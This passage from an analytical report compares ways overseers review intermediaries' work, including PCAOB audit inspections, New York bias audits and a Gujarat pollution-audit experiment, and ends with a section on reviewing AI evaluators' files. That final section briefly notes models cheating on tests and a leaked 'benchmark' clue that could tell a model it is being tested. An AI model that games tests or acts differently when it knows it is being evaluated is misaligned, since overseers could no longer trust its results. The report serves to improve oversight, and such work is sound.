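The table compares the four methods. Costs are relative, and a planted test can be cheap or impossible depending on the kind of work.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Cost to the overseer | Delay | Effect on the work it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File review | Skipped steps, unsupported conclusions | Convincing inventions, problems nobody recorded | Low | Any length, if the file survives unchanged | None, as the work is finished |
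| Reinspection | Problems the intermediary missed, false results | The reasons for a miss, problems since repaired | High, with a second visit for the subject | Usually weeks | None, if the intermediary cannot predict the choice |
| Direct observation | Rushed work, weak questioning | How the team works alone | High, with about one observer per surveyor | None | Possibly large |
| Planted test | Failure to recognise a known fault | Faults unlike the planted ones | Varies widely | Little | Small, if well disguised |

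File review is the natural first choice for an overseer that wants to know whether an accreditor's conclusions follow from its evidence. It is cheap enough to cover many cases, but a good result is weak evidence that the surveyors found every problem. Only reinspecting the hospital can show how often the accreditor misses serious deficiencies, and observing its surveyors at work is the best way to find out why.

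CMS could therefore observe most of its sample and still reinspect some hospitals at random, much as the IRS uses random audits to check its targeted ones. Sixty look-backs a year would cost roughly $1 million at 1997 prices. If the disparity rate were around 40 per cent, close to the last full-year figure for hospitals, two years of look-backs would let CMS estimate it to within about nine percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank accreditors but precise enough to detect a large change.

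Without look-backs, CMS will have trouble interpreting its new score. If an accreditor's process disparity rate falls from 25 to 10 per cent, CMS will know that the accreditor's teams examined more of the required conditions while observers were present, but not whether they miss fewer serious deficiencies when they work alone.

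## The access and records a review needs

File review takes few resources if an overseer has the files, but some overseers cannot get them. New York City cannot list the bias audits that employers there should have commissioned, and for years American inspectors could not read the papers of audit firms in China. Even an overseer with full access may be reading a file that someone altered after the work ended.

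### A complete list of files

An overseer can sample only the files it knows about. Local Law 144, New York City's hiring-algorithm law, makes finding them all difficult because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a hiring tool needs a yearly bias audit if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule a person's decision. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. If the other says its recruiters give more weight to the interview, an outsider has no easy way to check.

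*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an attempt to find out which employers complied. The researchers compiled a list from three sources: employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, top internship providers, and employers from their own pilot search for published audits. They removed companies with no presence near New York and drew 391 of the rest at random. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched these employers' websites and job pages for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. They found bias audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

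The 18 employers are 5 per cent of the sample, but the compliance rate could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100 per cent, if it covered only those 18. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits that the search had missed, and one said it did not use its tools for New York jobs, in order to comply.

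The missing audits probably differ from the published ones, which makes their absence matter more. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In American employment law, a common warning sign is that a tool selects one group less than 80 per cent as often as the most favoured group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that level. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below it, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the city's fines.

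Suppose employers commission 100 audits, of which 40 show a ratio below 80 per cent. They publish all 60 favourable audits but only four of the 40 unfavourable ones. A reviewer who reads every published audit will find a low ratio in 4 of 64, or 6 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. She cannot correct this by weighting her results, because the unpublished audits had no chance of selection.

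The city would do better to build its list from people who gain nothing by leaving employers out. It could ask bias auditors for their clients and software vendors for their customers, although it has no power over vendors based elsewhere. It could then compare the two lists to estimate how many employers are on neither. Suppose the auditors name 80 employers, the vendors name 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The auditors have then named two-thirds of the vendors' customers. If they have also named two-thirds of all the employers that use such tools, there are 120 in total, and 20 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, since an employer that avoids one list is likely to avoid the other.

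Nobody has a full list of audits because the city keeps no central register of them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 116 public audits by early November 2024 and describe extensive difficulties in identifying and archiving them. The city's list of its own AI tools may also be incomplete because, according to City & State (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use. A city spokesman pointed out that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that doesn't show that agencies reported all of them.

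### A right to read the files

Any company listed in the United States must have an auditor whom the PCAOB can inspect, wherever that auditor is based. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong had always obstructed it. Its legal powers were of little use there until Congress put pressure on the audited companies, through a 2020 law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. Rappler (2023) reports that about 200 China-based companies risked losing their American listings, and that the eventual deal followed more than a decade of negotiations.

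In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out what the board meant by complete access. The board had to be free to choose the firms and audits itself, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors had to be able to see complete work papers, keep whatever they needed, and interview everyone who had worked on the audit. A reviewer can use copies to compare one file with another, and interviews to ask why a test is missing.

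The board then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, with an inspection team more than double the usual size. The team reviewed eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The board deliberately chose kinds of audit that the Chinese authorities had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. Easier files would have been a poor test of access. The board reported that the authorities withheld and redacted nothing.

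PCAOB inspectors concluded that the auditors had too little evidence in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four in Hong Kong. The board called these rates unacceptable but said they were consistent with first inspections in other countries. The board had picked sensitive cases, so the seven failures in eight can't be used to estimate the rate for Chinese audits in general. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 47 per cent. But the two firms audited 40 per cent, by market share, of the US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the board had never been able to inspect such firms fully.

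The visit also filled gaps in the board's list. The board started with five audits. After the firms gave more detail about work they did for other firms' audits, the board added one such job at each firm. It added the eighth audit after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork.

Access can deteriorate after a successful test. According to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026), the SEC's chairman told senators in February that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The visit suggests the two sides are still cooperating, but another round of inspections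 aimed at the most sensitive files would be better evidence of full access.

An overseer with the right to read files may choose not to. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which replaced the rules in force during the PIP breast-implant fraud, requires file reviews. Article 44 requires national authorities to reassess each certifier at least once a year, with an on-site audit. Article 45 requires them to review an "appropriate number" of the certifier's assessments, following a written sampling plan that reflects the types and risks of the devices. They must check the manufacturer's documents as well as the certifier's conclusions. The regulation does not define "appropriate number", so an authority could comply with a sample too small to find an uncommon failure.

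### Files that nobody has altered

Besides missing many breaches, some auditors at the Australian advice firms told advisers to amend their files. ASIC found that they sometimes did this up to 12 months after the advice. In one file, the adviser had not properly compared the customer's existing pension fund with the one he recommended. The auditor told him to research the old fund and add the comparison. In another, the adviser had not properly recorded his meetings with the customer, and the auditor told him to write notes from memory.

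ASIC agreed that the missing research and notes were worth having. But it wanted late notes to show when they were written, and it wanted the customer to check them and have the final word if memories differed. It also expected the original gap to count against the adviser in the audit. Otherwise a later reader might find a proper comparison of the two funds and not realise that the adviser had made it long after giving the advice.

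A copy of the file from the day of the audit would prevent this confusion. Eight of the ten licensees that ASIC tested did not routinely keep one, and one explanation was that copies would take too much time and money. Adding a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, takes little time or money. If anyone edits the file, its contents no longer match the code. An accreditor could send its overseer each file's fingerprint on the day it finishes the work, without disclosing the file. The overseer could then detect any later change, although only a copy would show what the file used to contain.

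American audit rules require firms to keep their work papers for seven years. After issuing a report, the auditor has a limited time to assemble the final file. The limit was 45 days for many years, and in 2024 the PCAOB voted to cut it to 14. After that deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and any addition must show who made it, when and why. PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2024) lists retention of audit documentation among the areas where the firm fell short.

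The retention period also has to be at least as long as the gap between the overseer's visits. If an accreditor destroys its files after two years and the overseer visits every three, about a third of the files will be gone before the overseer can sample them. Even the files that survive may be hard to use. When the Australian institutions searched their records for risky advisers, they found that some older data was missing or unreliable, and that mergers and upgrades had left them with incompatible computer systems.

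### Keeping the selection secret

KPMG's American firm had done poorly in PCAOB inspections and badly wanted to improve. Senior staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). They then had colleagues review and revise work papers for some of those audits after KPMG had issued its audit reports. The SEC found that this led to a "substantial improvement" in the firm's 2016 inspection results. Staff obtained the list again in 2017. KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million.

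Random selection does not protect a review if the firm learns in advance which files will be checked. Suppose 10 per cent of a firm's files are faulty and the overseer draws 50 at random. The sample should contain about five faulty files. If the firm repairs four of the five before the review, the overseer will find one and estimate a failure rate of 2 per cent. Drawing 500 files would not help if the firm could repair the same share of the faulty ones.

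The overseer can make a leak much less useful by drawing the sample only after the files are locked. If it draws the sample on the morning it asks for the files, nobody can steal the list in advance. The PCAOB's shorter assembly period should also help, because it leaves a firm less time to rewrite papers after issuing a report. These measures fail if the intermediary learns of the selection while it is still doing the work, because it can then take more care over the selected cases.

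Short notice limits how much firms can prepare, but they need some time to find papers and free staff for interviews. In 2022 the PCAOB told the two firms in China and Hong Kong about its selections only after signing the August agreement, and fieldwork began in September. It gave much less warning for the audit it added after fieldwork had started.

An overseer could draw one random sample, announce half of it in advance and name the other half on arrival. If the surprise files are much worse, the firm has probably prepared the announced ones. Small samples would reveal only blatant preparation. With 20 files in each half, one failure among the announced files and eight among the surprise files would be hard to explain by chance, but two and six could easily be chance.

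### Who does the reviewing

The KPMG leak came from the overseer's staff. The SEC alleged that one PCAOB employee took inspection documents with him when he left for KPMG in 2015, and that a colleague still at the board sent him more while she was seeking a job at KPMG. An overseer can require staff to report job talks with a firm and immediately stop working on its files. It can also keep new recruits away from their former employers' files.

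Such rules are harder to apply to an overseer's leaders. When the SEC (2026) appointed Logothetis, it noted that he had retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after 40 years there. Few people learn how large audits go wrong without working on them, so an overseer that refused to hire anyone from the big firms would lose a lot of expertise. But outsiders can reasonably ask whether a board led by a firm's former partner will be strict with that firm.

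Reviewers also lose some independence when they rely on the intermediary to tell them where to look. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients and areas, and said this could mean inspecting more audits. Firms know their clients well, but inspectors would then be less likely to examine risks that a firm overlooks or plays down. The PCAOB's random picks would become more important as a check on those assessments. Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, reports that the board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

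Training records are weak evidence of a reviewer's competence, and testing the reviewer on files with planted faults is better. The SEC found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal exams, and that some had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, at times passing with fewer than 25 per cent of the answers correct.

### Confidentiality and candid notes

Firms have less reason to resist a review if the overseer keeps some of its findings private. By law, the PCAOB leaves its criticisms of a firm's quality controls out of the public report at first, and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. In September 2026, the PCAOB released withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB 2026). ASIC did not name the institutions behind most of its findings, partly because it had used compulsory powers that require confidentiality.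 The drawback is that outsiders can't check the overseer's work. They can't tell, for example, whether firms persuaded the PCAOB to drop findings from its 2025 inspections.

New York's law has the opposite problem, because an employer that must publish its bias audit has a reason to hide a bad one. If employers could file their audits confidentially with the city, the city would probably receive more of them. But job applicants would learn less, and employers might still worry that a court or federal agency could demand the audits.

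Critics of wide access also argue that it discourages candid notes. An auditor who expects a regulator to read her file may leave out a doubt about a client's revenue, or mention it only by telephone. Her colleagues then lose the warning too. This worry is reasonable because investigators can ask for much more than the formal file. The newsletter The Dig describes a Senate inquiry into KPMG that drew on more than 400,000 pages of documents and obtained work papers, emails and instant messages.

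Reviewers such as ASIC's may fail a file that records too little, which encourages auditors to write down the tests they did, but not necessarily their doubts. Whether they record doubts depends on what the overseer penalises. If it marks an auditor down for noting a worry about the revenue figures that she later resolved, other auditors will leave their worries out of the file. If it penalises only worries that nobody followed up, auditors can safely record the ones they resolved, but they will still be tempted to leave out any they had no time to pursue.

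ASIC's results show no sign that a regulator's interest made auditors record less, though the evidence is limited. Where ASIC thought the advice needed correcting, the licensees' auditors recommended action in 67 per cent of the audits ASIC had ordered and 58 per cent of the routine ones. The difference could be due to chance. The auditors were also writing about other people's mistakes, and they might be more guarded about doubts over their own work.

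An overseer can reduce the harm to candour by asking only for the final file as a routine, and for drafts and messages only when it has a specific reason. It should keep the power to demand them because the audit papers that KPMG's staff revised could have looked sound to an inspector, while earlier drafts or emails might have revealed the changes.

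## What happens after a failure is found, and whether it deters

When a reviewer finds a bad file, the overseer has to decide what to do about that file and about the files nobody has read. Suppose she reads 50 of an accreditor's 1,000 files at random and finds three bad ones. The best estimate is that the unread files contain about 57 more, though the total could plausibly be from about a dozen to 165. Correcting the three bad files helps only the three hospitals they cover.

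### From one bad file to the rest

The next step that takes the least work is to review more files where the failures cluster. If the accreditor has 20 surveyors with equal workloads and one of them produced all three bad files, this would happen by chance only about one time in 400, so the overseer should read the rest of that surveyor's files. It should not add any new failures to the original three when it estimates the accreditor's overall failure rate, because it chose the extra files on suspicion.

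If the failures are spread across surveyors, the overseer may have to review everything, which is slow. The overseer can also suspend the intermediary, which protects future patients, but someone else must then survey the hospitals.

Medicare has a numerical escalation rule for the bills it receives from doctors, hospitals and other "providers". Private contractors handle these bills and check samples of them. CMS's *Targeted Probe and Educate* describes up to three rounds of review, usually of 20 to 40 claims each, with teaching after each round. CMS instructs contractors to limit a further round to care given at least 45 days after the last teaching session, which gives the provider time to improve. One contractor, CGS, says in its *Targeted Probe and Educate (TPE)* that it may stop once the provider has improved and its error rate is below 25 per cent. If the rate is still high after three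 rounds, CGS refers the provider to CMS. The next step may be more rounds, a review of every claim before payment, an extrapolated repayment, or revocation.

An overseer could apply the same ladder to an accreditor's files, but the samples are so small that luck can affect the result. The table shows how often a provider that never improves would still get below 25 per cent in at least one of three rounds, if the contractor counts claims and samples them at random.

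| Provider's true error rate | Three rounds of 20 claims | Three rounds of 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 98% |
| 30% | 56% | 48% |
| 40% | 14% | 5% |

Repeated rounds protect a provider with a true error rate of 20 per cent, which would fail a single round of 20 claims more than a third of the time. But they also release about half of providers with a true error rate of 30 per cent. An overseer could reduce this problem by pooling the results of the later rounds before deciding.

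### When an overseer can extrapolate

An overseer extrapolates by estimating the total from a sample and basing the penalty on that estimate. Suppose a contractor draws 100 of a provider's 5,000 claims at random and finds an average overpayment of $40 per claim. The estimated total is $200,000. If the overpayments have a standard deviation of $120, the true total could easily be much lower, so a cautious contractor would demand about $100,000, the lower end of a 90 per cent confidence interval.

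Like any estimate of unread files, this one is valid only if the contractor drew the claims at random from a complete list. A targeted review can show that a provider has a problem, but not how much it owes. The reviewer's findings must also be right, because the calculation multiplies her mistakes. In this example, each dollar she wrongly disallows adds $50 to the estimated total.

CMS told Medicare contractors that, under a 2003 law, they may extrapolate a repayment only if there is a "sustained or high level of payment error" or if documented teaching has failed to correct the problem. The law did not define "high". RACmonitor's *New Medicare Program Integrity Manual Favors Auditors, Not Providers* reports that CMS's revised manual mentions an error rate of at least 50 per cent in an earlier review, but says it is unclear whether this is a definition.

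According to Morgan Lewis' *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation*, CMS's manual states that a contractor's breach of the sampling rules does not necessarily invalidate the overpayment estimate, so a provider who proves a breach may still owe the extrapolated debt. Some states set a precision requirement. Iowa Medicaid's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) requires 95 per cent confidence and a margin of error of no more than 5 per cent. Estimating the share of bad files to within five percentage points at that confidence level can take a sample of up to 385 files.

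Extrapolation suits overpayments because they can be added into a single sum. An overseer could also fine an accreditor for an estimated 60 bad surveys, but it could not fairly withdraw accreditation from 57 hospitals on that basis, because the estimate doesn't identify the hospitals.

### How large the sanction must be

Poor work stops paying when

selection probability × reviewer sensitivity × sanction > gain from poor work

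If the overseer reads 2 per cent of files and the reviewer recognises poor work half the time, any given poor file has a 1 per cent chance of being caught. To deter poor work, the sanction must therefore exceed 100 times the gain from it. An accreditor that saves $3,000 by sending a team home a day early would need to face a sanction of more than $300,000.

A fixed fine deters less as poor work spreads. A fine of 120 times the gain is enough to deter one rushed survey. But if the accreditor rushes 100 surveys in a year and can be fined only once, it has a 63 per cent chance of being caught. It then expects to pay 76 times the gain from one survey and to gain 100 times that amount. Extrapolation solves this by charging for the failures the sample represents. At 2 per cent selection, each failure the reviewer finds stands for 50, so the overseer can charge for 50. Because the reviewer detects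 half the bad files selected, the accreditor expects to pay half the charge for every bad file, and a charge of just over twice the gain is enough to deter it. One detected failure still leads to a bill of about 100 times the gain, but the total now rises with each failure found.

These calculations assume that careless work always leaves a fault and careful work never does. Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, propose a more realistic model. The chance of a reported deficiency in an inspection is

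q × π(a)

Here π(a) is the chance that the auditor's work is deficient, given effort a, and q is the chance that the inspectors detect and report a deficiency that exists. Deterrence depends on how far extra effort would reduce π. If careless surveys contain a failure 30 per cent of the time and careful ones 10 per cent, the sanction must be five times as large as the one given by the simple formula.

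If surveyors fail because they don't know what an unsafe ward looks like, more effort may not reduce π, and no fine will improve their work. They need training, which is why Medicare teaches providers between rounds. A fine may still persuade the accreditor to hire better surveyors.

Deterrence also requires intermediaries to have some idea of the odds of selection, but they may know them too well. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large audit firms' inspections of their own work. Teams could often predict these inspections, and they concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm went on to select. The selection probability was close to one for those audits and close to zero for the rest.

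The overseer must also impose the sanction. An overseer that depends on one large intermediary may never dare to suspend it. Intermediaries can also contest findings. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft PCAOB report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final one before publication. CLS Blue Sky Blog quotes a law firm telling readers in July 2026 that there had never been a better time to challenge the PCAOB's findings. If auditors believe that, the expected sanction has fallen, even if inspectors review as many audits as carefully as before.

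Clients and investors impose part of the sanction. Liu and Matsuno cite evidence that PCAOB disciplinary action against Deloitte made it harder for the firm to keep clients and slowed its fee growth. The public inspection reports do not name the audited companies, but when an auditor has few clients, investors can sometimes guess which ones were involved. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues found in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* that, in those cases, share prices rose after clean inspections and fell after inspections that found deficiencies.

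### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution board, the overseer in this case. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the board. The plants chose and paid the auditors. A typical audit cost about 24,000 rupees, but proper measurements at a textile plant would cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The board could strike off auditors for false reports, but it considered the reports unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

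The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 plants in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the treatment plants, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
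- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20 per cent figure.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made these "back-checks" at some control plants, whose auditors did not expect them. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93 per cent of control plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of back-check readings. An overseer could have noticed this bunching just under the limit by comparing the reports, but it would not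 have proved fabrication, because plants might really have cut their emissions just enough to comply.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the control auditors' reports than in the back-checks. The treatment reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported fewer plants as compliant in the treatment group than in the control group, so the result can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme. However, the researchers favoured control plants whose auditors also worked in the treatment group when choosing which to back-check, so those plants were not a random sample.

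The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Nearly all of this difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants faced the greatest risk of closures and power cuts, which the board mostly reserved for extreme violations. The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

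### Why the result does not isolate back-checks

Duflo and her co-authors had too few plants to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much of the improvement came from back-checks. Random assignment alone might have helped, because an auditor no longer had to please a plant to win its business. The higher fee may also have helped, because it covered the cost of real measurements. The researchers argue that the changes reinforce one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks.

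The evidence on the separate parts is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative. Pollution readings in treatment auditors' reports rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors of control plants also reported more accurately after a recent back-check, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them again.

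The costs suggest that auditors cared about more than accuracy pay. Falling from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter cost an auditor 17,500 rupees per audit, but not taking the readings saved about 26,000 in travel and laboratory costs. On these averages, an auditor would still have made money by fabricating readings. Auditors may also have feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence. Treatment auditors had reported higher pollution from the first year, before the researchers had specified any penalty for inaccuracy.

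An overseer that adds only file review to a system like Medicare accreditation should expect a smaller effect than the one in Gujarat. Hospitals would still choose and pay their accreditors, as plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old rules. Gujarat's back-checks were also reinspections, not file reviews.

### Whether PCAOB inspections improved audits

The PCAOB is a closer test of file review, because companies still choose and pay the auditors whose work papers it reads. The PCAOB did not randomly assign its inspections for research, so researchers have had to find other comparisons.

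Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* uses confidential PCAOB data to follow audits after an inspection. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) summarises the results. In the year after the PCAOB criticised an audit, the firm spent 9 per cent more hours on that client than on clients whose audits the PCAOB had not inspected, and partners spent 20 per cent more. Two years after the criticism, fewer of these clients had to restate their accounts. Auditors also spent more hours on uninspected audits run by the same office or partner as a criticised audit.

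The opposite happened after a clean inspection, which was the outcome for 72 per cent of inspected audits. Audit quality fell the next year and hours fell the year after. Auditors knew that a pass made another inspection less likely, and some may have concluded they had been doing more work than necessary. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not cut back.

Part of this pattern could arise without deterrence. Inspectors are more likely to criticise an audit in an unusually bad year and to pass it in an unusually good one, and the next year will probably be closer to normal. The extra work on uninspected audits is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that auditors responded to the criticism.

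*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) used the gradual start of PCAOB oversight to help separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms that followed the accounting scandals of the time. The date a company came under oversight depended on its financial year and its auditor's place in the inspection schedule. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. But their trust could have grown even if audits had not improved.

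*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* examines auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls. When inspectors found more deficiencies in audits of these controls, auditors issued more adverse opinions, including to companies that deserved them because their accounts contained misstatements. This suggests that auditors were not just issuing adverse opinions indiscriminately to protect themselves.

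The audit industry doubts that the inspectors' findings matter so much. Its analysis of 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022 appears in an article published by NACD, an association of company directors. It counts 1,451 audits as deficient, but only 37 led to a major restatement. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts one restatement among 312 audits inspected in 2025. Most deficient audits, then, did not lead to accounts later found to be badly wrong. But the audits were not necessarily sound, since a misstatement that nobody discovers never leads to a restatement.

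Aobdia argues that the criticism can't be only about paperwork, because partners would not spend so many extra hours on trivial matters. But they might do so to avoid a second bad report. The later fall in restatements is stronger evidence, since tidier work papers alone would not make a client's accounts more accurate.

### What stricter review costs

Auditors may respond to inspections by writing more down without checking more. The PCAOB studies do not measure this defensive paperwork directly. An overseer can look for it by combining file review with reinspection. If an accreditor's files improve but its surveyors miss as many serious deficiencies as before, the extra effort has probably gone into the files. Reviewers can help discourage defensive paperwork by marking down a missing note only when its absence leaves a conclusion unsupported.

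A pass mark can also lower the quality of good work. Aobdia concludes that auditors in several cases moved towards the level needed to avoid a published finding, so those who had exceeded it did less. If an overseer also graded how far files exceed the pass mark, careful intermediaries would have a reason to keep exceeding it. Aobdia also suggests random inspections, so that auditors can't safely reduce their effort after passing one.

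Stricter review costs money too. Audit fees, which clients pay, rose where inspectors found more deficiencies. Duflo and her co-authors tentatively estimate that the reforms in Gujarat cost $1,300 per plant and brought cleaner air and water worth $7,300, but they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

Some intermediaries will leave the market. Liu and Matsuno cite research showing that PCAOB inspections drove out lower-quality auditors, which is a benefit as long as enough competent ones remain. Medicare has only nine approved accreditors, so losing one or two could leave some types of facility with little choice. Other intermediaries may stay but avoid difficult work. Kellogg Insight reports that large audit firms became more likely to drop a difficult client after a bad inspection. An accreditor could likewise turn away a struggling hospital whose file might embarrass it.

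## Reviewing the files of AI evaluators

An AI evaluator can keep a much fuller file than a hospital surveyor. The surveyor writes down part of what she saw and heard, and a later reader has little other evidence. Tests of an AI model run on a computer, which can save every instruction, command and answer, so a reviewer can check more of the work without repeating it. But she may have thousands of transcripts to read, and the developer may control her access to them.

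### What the file should contain

The table lists the failures that each part of a complete evaluation file can reveal. The last column gives the cases where the reviewer needs the model as well as the file.

| Part of the file | Failure it can reveal | When the reviewer needs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and safeguards | The evaluator tested a different version from the one released | If the developer may have supplied a different model from the one it named |
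| Test plan, dated before testing began | Selective reporting, or a pass mark that moved after the results came in | Never |
| Prompts, tools, and limits on time and attempts | Weak effort to draw out the model's abilities | To learn what a better effort would have achieved |
| Transcripts | Cheating counted as success, refusals, broken tools | To learn how the model would have done without the fault |
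| Scoring code and the answers it scored | Right answers marked wrong, or wrong answers marked right | Never, since she can rescore the saved answers |
| List of excluded runs, with reasons | Selective reporting | To replace runs that nobody saved |
| Exchanges with the developer | Pressure to change the tests or the conclusions | Never |
| Drafts of the report | Conclusions that changed without new evidence | Never |

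Suppose an evaluator tries three sets of prompts on the same tasks, and the model succeeds on 5, 8 and 30 per cent of the tasks respectively. A report that gives only the 5 per cent figure is misleading about the model, even though the figure is correct for that set of prompts. A reviewer could find the omitted results from the test plan and a full list of runs. If the evaluator might have deleted runs, the reviewer can ask the developer for its own log of the evaluator's requests. If that log shows 6,000 runs and the file holds 5,000, the evaluator should be able to explain the difference.

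Evaluators have good reasons to exclude some runs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) remove incomplete runs before analysing the rest in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by researchers at government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and several other organisations. But if a model often runs out of time on the hardest tasks, dropping those runs will raise its success rate.

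Transcripts can show that a model failed for reasons unrelated to its ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that bugs in a test can make a pass rate understate what a model can do. When AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests, it found refusals by the models and faults in the tools it had given them. In a test of dangerous abilities, a fault that makes a model look less capable than it is is worse than one that makes it look too capable, because it gives false reassurance.

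A reviewer cannot tell from the file how much better the model would have done with working tools or more attempts. To find out, someone has to rerun the evaluation, often many times, because a model's results vary between runs. If the evaluator reported 30 successes in 100 runs and another 100 runs produce 40, the difference could easily be chance.

A rerun can also repeat the original mistake. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later. A rerun would have given the model the same clue, but a careful reader of the transcripts could have spotted it.

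### What published bias audits leave out

Without the file, an outsider has only the evaluator's report. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, shows that such a report can be of little use. They collected 116 bias audits from 44 reports published under New York City's hiring-algorithm law, which requires employers to publish only a summary.

About three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants. Another 16 per cent used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little real data, and for the other 9 per cent the researchers could not tell which kind was used. In one audit that used test data, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Both results may be unrelated to how the tool treats real applicants.

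Even an audit based on real applicants may include few or none from the employer that published it, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Four employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue seem to contain results from the same analysis. That may be legal, but a job applicant reading one of the reports could not tell how the tool had performed at that employer. The researchers also could not reliably compare one year's audit with the next, because without a version number they did not know whether the tool had changed. Some employers had also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

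In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculations. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 80 per cent of the men's, right at the usual warning level. If another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate falls to 40 in 150, or 53 per cent of the men's. If the tool selected all 50, the women's rate rises to 120 per cent of the men's. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below the warning level. They made the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

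A reviewer with the auditors' files could find out which data they had used, which version of the tool they had tested, and whether two reports shared an analysis, but not the race of applicants who never disclosed it.

### Broken scoring in SWE-bench Verified

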